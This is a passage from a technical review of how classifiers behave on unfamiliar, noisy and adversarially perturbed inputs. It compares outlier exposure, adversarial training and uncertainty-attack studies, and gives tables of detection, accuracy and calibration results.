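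To test transfer, Gupta and colleagues gave the model an extra label, "invalid", and trained it on one kind of damage at a time. A model trained on sorted words detected at least 99% of texts with reversed or shuffled words, but only 29% of texts with deleted words. A model trained on deleted words transferred much better, detecting 91% to 95% of texts with sorted, reversed or shuffled words. That model still detected only 42% of the ungrammatical sentences that a crude translation system produced. These figures measure detection with an extra label, not entropy, but they also suggest that the model learns signs of particular kinds of damage.

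### One gradient step away from noise

Images of pure noise are a simpler test, since none of the labels can be correct. Goodfellow and colleagues showed an MNIST-trained network 10,000 images, with each pixel drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. They counted an error whenever the network assigned any label a probability above 50%. The error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on the errors was 92.8%.

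Training on such noise cut the error rate to zero without harming accuracy on clean digits. But a single gradient-sign step from a noise image still produced an image that fooled the network. Training had lowered confidence on typical noise images but not on every image close to them. Unlike adversarial training, noise training did not significantly reduce test error on real digits.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, compared two ways of training a network to have low confidence on noise, and measured how far the effect of each carries over. They made noise images from random or rearranged pixels, blurred them, and trained one network to have low confidence on them. For a second network, each training step searched within 0.3 per pixel of a noise image for the input with the highest confidence,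 then lowered confidence on that input. The table gives average confidence in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Confident inputs near noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise after a 200-step attack | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| SVHN | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
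| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-10 after an attack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 |

The search fixed the weakness that Goodfellow and colleagues had found, and it also reduced confidence on attacked photographs, which the network had never trained on. Both methods also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, but they had no effect on confidence for CIFAR-100 or classroom images, which are closer in structure to the training photographs.

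Hein and colleagues also prove that such training cannot eliminate high confidence far from the data. In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, there are always inputs far from the data with confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Multiplying a noise image by a large enough number produces such inputs. For CIFAR-10, the median multiplier needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after training with the search. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 in both cases. Most of these inputs are outside the valid range of pixel values, so the result matters less for real images.

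A search can also start from something other than noise. In *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) trained a second network to generate images that differed from the training data but that the classifier labelled confidently, and trained the classifier to be unsure about them. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one (50% is chance). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, AUROC was about 12% higher on average than with an earlier method that generated images close to the training data.

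### Prior Networks

When an ordinary classifier gives every label a similar probability, the image may be ambiguous or it may be unlike the training data. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) separates these cases with a network that outputs a distribution over possible predictions. The network gives each label $c$ a positive number $a_c$, and the probability of that label is $a_c$ divided by the total. A larger total means less uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

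For example, the outputs (10, 10, 10) and (1, 1, 1) both give cat, chicken and dog a probability of one third. The first output suits an ambiguous picture, and the second suits an unfamiliar one. Knowledge uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions that the distribution allows. It is 0.03 for the first output and 0.27 for the second.

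To defend against attacks, Malinin and Gales train on clean images and on images perturbed by a gradient-sign step towards a wrong label. The target is 101 for the correct label of a clean image, 2 for the correct label of a perturbed image, and 1 for every other label. With ten labels, this gives the correct label a target probability of 0.92 on clean images. On perturbed images, the correct label gets 0.18 and every other label gets 0.09. The method thus lowers confidence on perturbed images while keeping the correct label slightly more probable than the others, as CCAT does for perturbations just inside its limit.

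They tested the network with multi-step attacks designed to change the label while keeping the prediction's uncertainty looking normal. The attack score combines both aims and has a maximum of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the attacks scored only 0.25 against this network after 1,000 steps, but they reached the maximum against networks given ordinary training or standard adversarial training. The network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

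This experiment shows transfer from a single-step attack to a stronger one, but it didn't include unfamiliar images. A separate experiment did, and it used real photographs to train Prior Networks to give high uncertainty. A network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as its unfamiliar images, detected SVHN with an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 89.5% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. A network trained on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as its unfamiliar images, detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 57.8%, compared with 76.5% for the ensemble. A network can therefore be poor at detecting similar photographs, depending on which unfamiliar images it was trained with.

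### Training on epistemic uncertainty

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, did test unfamiliar images after training only on familiar ones and their perturbed copies. They use five networks with dropout, which randomly switches off some units, so that repeated runs give different predictions. Epistemic uncertainty, written $U$, has the same formula as knowledge uncertainty and measures how much these predictions disagree. Each training step works as follows:

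1. Compute the ordinary loss on a batch of clean images.
2. Choose a random step size ε between 0 and 0.02.
3. Move the images in the direction that reduces disagreement, $x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x U(x))$.
4. Add a penalty unless disagreement has risen in proportion to the step:

$$5\left(\frac{U(x') - U(x)}{\log K} - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.02}\right)^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of labels. At the largest step, the target is the greatest possible disagreement, in which each prediction puts all its probability on one label and the predictions are divided evenly among the labels. If each prediction were itself uniform over the labels, $U$ would be zero. The method therefore lowers the confidence of the average prediction by making the individual predictions disagree, whereas RCAD makes a single network's prediction more uniform.

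A practical detector should rarely flag familiar inputs, so Everett and colleagues score detectors only at thresholds that flag at most 1% of these inputs. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Gradient sign, original label | Epistemic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Noise | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
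| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope, a set of object pictures | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Noise | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Ordinary ensembles often failed to detect even pure noise at this strict setting. Epistemic training fixed most of those failures. The improvement carried over to real pictures, though hardly at all on ImageNet, and it did not help CIFAR-10 networks detect house numbers. When an attack lowered the networks' uncertainty about the house numbers, however, epistemic training scored 0.84 and ordinary training 0.57. Epistemic training reduced accuracy on clean images by 5% on CIFAR-10, 7% on ImageNet, and at most 2% elsewhere.

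### When the effect carries over

Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs carries over better when the training examples are varied. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, first trained networks to be unsure about training images with added noise. The networks quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected other unfamiliar images no better than before. Varied photographs from the web raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. With Wikipedia sentences as the unfamiliar text, the average rose from 61.6% to 89.3% for a classifier of film reviews.

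The effect could carry over to test inputs unlike the training outliers. A house-number classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions on photographs of natural scenes became better at detecting emojis. But a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came only from the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

These results suggest that low confidence carries over best when the network cannot identify the training outliers by one simple sign. Damaging text or adding noise in a fixed way creates such a sign. Varied outliers make it harder for the network to rely on one, and a search keeps looking for inputs on which the network is still confident. Even then, transfer is weakest for inputs that closely resemble the training data. The results of CCAT and epistemic training show that real outliers are not strictly necessary, but epistemic training worked much better on simple images than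 on ImageNet.

The evidence for better accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is much weaker. Of these studies, only the one by Shinoda and colleagues tested this on natural data from other sources, and it found no consistent gain. This is unsurprising, since raising entropy on an input with no correct answer doesn't directly teach the model which answers are correct on other inputs. But one question-answering study with four fixed kinds of damage cannot rule out a gain from perturbations that target spurious features, as RCAD's perturbations are meant to.

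### Synthesised examples in 2025 and 2026

Generative models can now supply varied outliers on demand. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3 70B to write unfamiliar text, then trained a smaller model to assign it to a separate class. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar texts that a detector wrongly accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The column for existing methods gives the best result among four methods that score an ordinary classifier's confidence in different ways.

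| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Best existing method | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 61.9 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Unethical chatbot replies | Maths problems | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Unethical chatbot replies | Other harmful replies, first set | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| Unethical chatbot replies | Other harmful replies, second set | 91.7 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

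Synthetic text was as good as real text for distant topics but clearly worse for similar ones. In the fourth row, accuracy on familiar text also fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. Accuracy on familiar text differs from row to row, which indicates that each test had its own detector. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that one detector would recognise unanticipated kinds of text.

For images, some methods synthesise outliers inside the network instead. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) fits a Gaussian distribution to the hidden-layer features of each class, draws outliers from its tails, and trains the network to separate them from real features. *GOOD* (2025) uses an image generator to make whole pictures, and reports that this makes the outliers more diverse. According to *BootOOD* (2025), even carefully chosen outliers may miss the fine distinctions between similar classes,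 and accommodating many kinds of outlier can reduce ordinary accuracy.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained on outliers tend to overfit to irrelevant differences between datasets, such as image style. Training on more outliers will not necessarily help. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) reports that, for detecting unfamiliar objects in street scenes, the quality of the labels on synthetic objects mattered more than their number.

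## How models trained each way behave on unfamiliar inputs

Setlur and colleagues also tested their trained networks on attacked and corrupted images, without changing any settings.

### Accuracy under a gradient-sign attack

Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on clean images, then after a single gradient-sign step.

| Training | CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
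| Ordinary | 28.5, 24.7 | 76.4, 67.4 | 95.2, 88.3 |
| Gradient sign | 27.1, 27.2 | 73.2, 73.1 | 93.1, 92.9 |
| ADA | 28.7, 27.0 | 76.5, 72.7 | 95.2, 88.1 |
| ME-ADA | 29.4, 27.6 | 77.1, 74.8 | 95.6, 93.1 |
| RCAD | 30.4, 28.1 | 77.3, 74.5 | 95.7, 93.0 |

Under attack, RCAD is slightly more accurate than gradient-sign training on all three datasets, but only because its accuracy without the attack is 2.6 to 4.1 points higher. The attack lowers accuracy by 2.3 to 2.8 points with RCAD, by at most 0.2 with gradient-sign training, and by 3.8 to 9.0 with ordinary training. RCAD therefore gives some resistance, although it never trains the network to label a perturbed image correctly. ME-ADA does train for the original label and performs about as well as RCAD, so the results in the table are no reason to prefer lowering confidence to raising it.

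The attack was also very mild. Stronger attacks with a limit of 0.03 per pixel make an ordinary network mislabel almost every CIFAR-10 image, but here the ordinary network kept 93% of its clean accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found that 11 ordinary ImageNet networks kept an average of 12% of their clean accuracy under gradient-sign and PGD attacks, compared with 52% for adversarially trained versions of the same networks. The 92.9% for gradient-sign training on CIFAR-10 is equally implausible as a measure of robustness, since the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard scores about 75% under AutoAttack.

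### What a stronger test would add

A multi-step attack would show whether the gradient-sign network is robust. Its accuracy barely changes under the attack it was trained on, but the same is true of networks with catastrophic overfitting.

RCAD needs the multi-step test for a different reason. Its training changes the network's predictions along the loss gradient at each training image, and a single-step attack follows the sign of the same gradient. Starting the attack from a random point near the image, or using another network's gradient, would show whether the network also resists attacks in other directions.

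An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that checks how an input's scores respond to random noise. It detects attacks that look for the smallest possible change, because they stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction. A successful attack must find a wrong prediction that is as stable under noise as the prediction for a normal image, but no more confident. An adaptive attack on RCAD could maximise the gap between a wrong label's score and the correct label's score, and try many step sizes.

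Softening the training target can improve accuracy under a strong attack. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) replace the original label with a mixture of that label and the predictions of a running average of the network's weights. The original label keeps the highest probability, but that probability is below 100%. With a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.8% to 50.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.0% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The gains are small, but AutoAttack is a far harder test than the one used for RCAD.

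### How extreme confidence imitates robustness

A network can also withstand an attack because its confidence is so extreme that the attacker cannot tell which changes are working. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect without retraining by dividing a text classifier's scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. This changes the probabilities but not the predicted labels. A temperature far below 1 pushes confidence towards 100%, and one far above 1 pushes the probabilities towards an even split.

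The picture has scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. If a small change lowers the chicken score by 0.5, the probability of chicken falls from 0.69 to 0.57, so the attacker can see that the change helped. At a temperature of 0.1, the same change lowers the probability from 0.999994 to 0.9991, a drop about 130 times smaller. An attack that compares many such changes then gets very little information about which ones help. Gradient-sign attacks ignore the size of the gradient, but they can also fail if the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

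The table shows percentage accuracy on film reviews, for clean text and under three attacks that change words or letters. DDi-AT is an adversarial training method that happens to make networks extremely confident.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Same model, confidence raised to 99.98% | 89.0 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
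| Same model, confidence lowered to 50% | 89.0 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 88.2 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| DDi-AT | 87.9 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |

Raising confidence roughly tripled accuracy under attack, although the same inputs remained damaging. DDi-AT's apparent gain has a similar cause. Raina and colleagues traced its high confidence to a step that normalises gradients during training, and adding that step to ordinary training had nearly the same effect. An evaluator can check for this illusory gain by adjusting the temperature before attacking, which makes most of it disappear.

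Lowering confidence helped much less, even when the two labels had almost equal probabilities. RCAD lowers confidence only mildly and only on perturbed inputs, so this illusion probably does not explain its results. Reporting each network's confidence and repeating the attack at several temperatures would settle whether it does.

### Corrupted images

Setlur and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression. Networks trained with RCAD or ME-ADA were consistently more accurate than those trained the ordinary way, by about 25 percentage points on some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise and glass blur. Setlur and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two methods.

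The corruption results are better evidence than the attack results, because the corruptions were not designed around a network's gradient and the gains are much larger. But they do not show that lowering confidence causes the gains, since ME-ADA does equally well. The benefit may come from training on heavily perturbed images of any kind.

Standard adversarial training has had mixed results on corrupted images. In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, ordinary ImageNet networks kept 66% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, and adversarially trained ones kept 62%. On sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, the figures were 60% and 63%. Neither difference is statistically significant. The adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy (74% against 82%), so their absolute accuracy is probably no higher on either kind of image.

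The type of corruption matters too. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) randomly swapped pixel values in CIFAR-10 images. With 26% of the values swapped, a large PGD-trained network was 31.7% accurate, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary network of the same design. A much smaller network, trained with adversarial training, label smoothing and a penalty on large weights, reached 63.1%. It overtook the large PGD-trained network once about 11% of the values were swapped.

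On MNIST, a PGD-trained network performed worse than an undefended one when the same amount was added to every pixel (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018, *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*). This mostly changes the background brightness, and people can still read the digits easily. Almost all of the PGD-trained network's first-layer filters were zero, and the remaining three only rescaled each pixel and applied a threshold. That removes perturbations of up to 0.3, but changing every pixel by the same amount can put the background on the wrong side of the threshold.

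### Confidence on clean and attacked images

The RCAD robustness tests report only accuracy, not confidence, entropy or calibration, and they include no images without a valid label. They therefore don't show whether the low confidence that models learn on RCAD's perturbed training images extends to a photograph of an unknown object.

There is more evidence about adversarially trained networks. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust networks were less confident overall and much less confident in their mistakes. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks were often more confident when wrong than when right.

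The next table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for using confidence to separate correctly classified clean images from successfully attacked ones. Chance is 50. Square Attack makes random changes without using gradients.

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.7 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 52.6 | 82.8 |
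| CIFAR-100 | Square Attack | 80.7 | 86.3 |

Robust networks have a large advantage under PGD and a much smaller one under Square Attack. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the networks have overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used in training. These attacks search for any wrong label, so an attack that searches for confident mistakes would probably reduce the advantage, as such an attack did for CCAT. For ordinary networks, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports an AUROC of only 37% under PGD, even at a perturbation limit of 2/255.

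Factors other than adversarial training also affect these figures. Grabinski and colleagues found that a network's confidence changes with its downsampling method and activation function. One robust network with improved downsampling was confident when right and unsure when wrong, while the confidence of another adversarially trained network with the same basic architecture varied much more.

### Less overconfident is not the same as calibrated

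The usual way to compute calibration error is to group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. Underconfidence counts as much as overconfidence. Suppose a robust network is 90% accurate with an average confidence of 65%, and an ordinary one is 95% accurate with an average confidence of 98%. The robust network is underconfident by 25 points on average, while the ordinary one is overconfident by 3.

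Grabinski and colleagues give average calibration errors of 0.19 for robust networks and 0.67 for ordinary ones on clean CIFAR-10 images. The 0.67 figure cannot be a calibration error of the usual kind, because a network that labels 95% of images correctly would have an error of only 0.05 even if it were fully certain of every label. Their general formula includes an exponent that can give extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, which may explain the figure. They also say that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated on clean data, although these networks are consistently less overconfident.

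Hesse and colleagues found no improvement in calibration on ImageNet. Their measure, which combines two versions of calibration error, averaged 0.0056 for the 11 ordinary networks and 0.0068 for the adversarially trained ones. This difference is in the opposite direction from the CIFAR-10 result, though the evidence for it is weak. Across all 326 networks in their study, robustness to attack had no significant correlation with calibration. They suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because those studies used fewer and older networks.

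Some recent methods try to correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) searches for small perturbations that reveal underconfidence, and trains on these as well as on ordinary adversarial examples. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) adds uncertainty calibration to the adversarial training of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 2/255, the resulting model was more accurate and better calibrated than the earlier methods in the comparison.

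### Why training for confidence can reduce it

Each adversarial training update raises the probability of the original label on a perturbed image, yet the finished network is usually less confident. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, explain this with a two-label example. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind have label A with probability $z$ and label B otherwise. The network gives A a probability of α on the clean input, and an attacker can lower the probability of the correct label by β. The average loss is then

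$$-z\log(\alpha - \beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

Without an attacker, β is zero and the best prediction is $z$. With $z = 0.9$ and β = 0.2, the best prediction on the clean input falls to 0.74. The perturbed input then gives A a probability of 0.54 when the label is A, but gives B a probability of only 0.06 when the label is B. Training on each example raises the correct label's probability, and this effect is much stronger for B. B is nine times rarer, so the two effects balance at 0.74. In general, the attack multiplies the best prediction's distance from 50% by $1 - 2\beta$.

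The formula applies to ambiguous inputs. If every input of this kind has label A, the second term of the loss disappears and, for a fixed β, higher confidence in A always lowers the loss. For clear images, the conflict has to come from something else, such as nearby images of another class (as in the two-input example by Stutz and colleagues) or a network that cannot fit every perturbed image. The derivation also assumes that the attacker can shift every prediction by the same amount, whatever the network learns.

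### Images with no valid label

An adversarially trained network can make uncertain predictions on unfamiliar photographs without any search for inputs that fool it. Wu and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-100 images, most of which belong to classes absent from the training data. The ordinary network's predictions mostly had low entropy, while the adversarially trained one's had high entropy on average.

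High entropy on unfamiliar images helps detect them only if entropy on familiar images is lower. Wu and colleagues found that the robust network's entropy was also high on clean CIFAR-10 images. This may be why gradient-sign training did not help CIFAR-10 networks detect images of house numbers as unfamiliar in the tests by Everett and colleagues.

Searching for inputs that a model classifies confidently gives a very different result. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa started from random noise and took 100 gradient steps towards each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Two PGD-trained networks reached 100% confidence for every class, as did an undefended one. The images still looked like noise, apart from extra blue near the corners of those classified as ships. The noise test by Stutz and colleagues later gave a similar result for standard adversarial training.

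These results are compatible with those of Grabinski and colleagues. The comparison of 71 networks measured average confidence on photographs and on small perturbations of them, while the noise test measured the highest confidence a search could reach far from any photograph. Adversarial training controls predictions only within a small distance of each training image. In a linear two-label classifier, for example, halving the weights reduces confidence everywhere except on the decision boundary. If the weight vector originally had length 1, the distance from the boundary at which confidence reaches 99.9% only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, so a search that can go that far will still find a confident prediction.

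Adversarial training does not always lead to full confidence on noise. When Galloway, Tanay and Taylor repeated the search on their small networks, confidence reached only 32% to 63% without a penalty on large weights, and 41% to 81% with one. The resulting images looked somewhat like training images. Their search used fewer and smaller steps than the original, so the comparison is uneven. They also took a single gradient step from 1,000 noise images, using the same step for a small network and the big PGD-trained one. The gap between the two highest probabilities was more than twice as large for the big network. The small networks differ from the big one in size, design and training target, any of which could explain the difference in confidence.

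### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker may want to change a network's confidence without changing its predicted label. An overconfidence attack lowers the prediction's entropy so that a doubtful input passes without human review. An underconfidence attack raises the entropy so that the system sends too many inputs for human review. Ledda and colleagues implement both attacks with PGD. The overconfidence attack pushes the prediction towards the label that already has the highest probability, and the underconfidence attack pushes all labels towards equal probability.

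The uncertainty span measures a model's vulnerability as the difference between the highest and lowest prediction entropy an attacker can reach within the perturbation limit. If an attacker can move the entropy of the model's prediction for a picture between 0.2 and 1.5, the span is 1.3. A small span also limits more complicated attacks, such as raising confidence on wrong predictions and lowering it on correct ones.

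Ledda and colleagues argue that standard adversarial training limits how far an attacker can raise or lower a network's entropy. With two labels, entropy is highest on the decision boundary, so a network that keeps attackers away from the boundary also keeps them away from maximum entropy. Adversarially trained networks are also less confident, so their entropy starts higher and an attacker must lower it further to reach near certainty. The researchers attacked 23 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with 150 steps of PGD and concluded that adversarial training protects uncertainty estimates without a special defence.

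The argument about the upper end is weaker with many labels. If a ten-label network gives the original label a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09, its entropy is 2.27, almost the maximum of 2.30, although the predicted label has not changed. An underconfidence attack can therefore succeed even if label changes are prevented. The argument about the lower end is also incomplete, because a higher starting entropy doesn't limit how fast an attack can reduce it.

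Good calibration does not guarantee protection against attacks either. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested attacks on the confidence that language models state in words. One method of eliciting these statements produced much less overconfidence and better calibration than the others, but attacks changed its answers and stated confidence more. Stated confidence differs from the probability a classifier assigns to a label, but in both cases, accurate confidence on normal inputs is little evidence of how much an attacker can change it.

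Attacks can also disguise unfamiliar images as familiar ones. *HALO* (2025) illustrates the problem with points on a plane, where two regions contain the known classes and two others contain outliers. A classifier could in principle label every known point correctly and detect every outlier, even under attack. But adversarial training on the known classes alone did not produce such a classifier, because it includes no attacked outliers. *HALO* proposes attacking both the known examples and the outliers during training.

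*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its detection method, which perturbs each test image before scoring it, works better on a robust CIFAR-10 network than on an ordinary one. The method was especially good at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, such as those in CIFAR-100. But "robust" does not always mean resistant to attack. The robust network in the main comparison was trained with a method known for its accuracy on corrupted images, so the result is not clear evidence that standard adversarial training improves detection.
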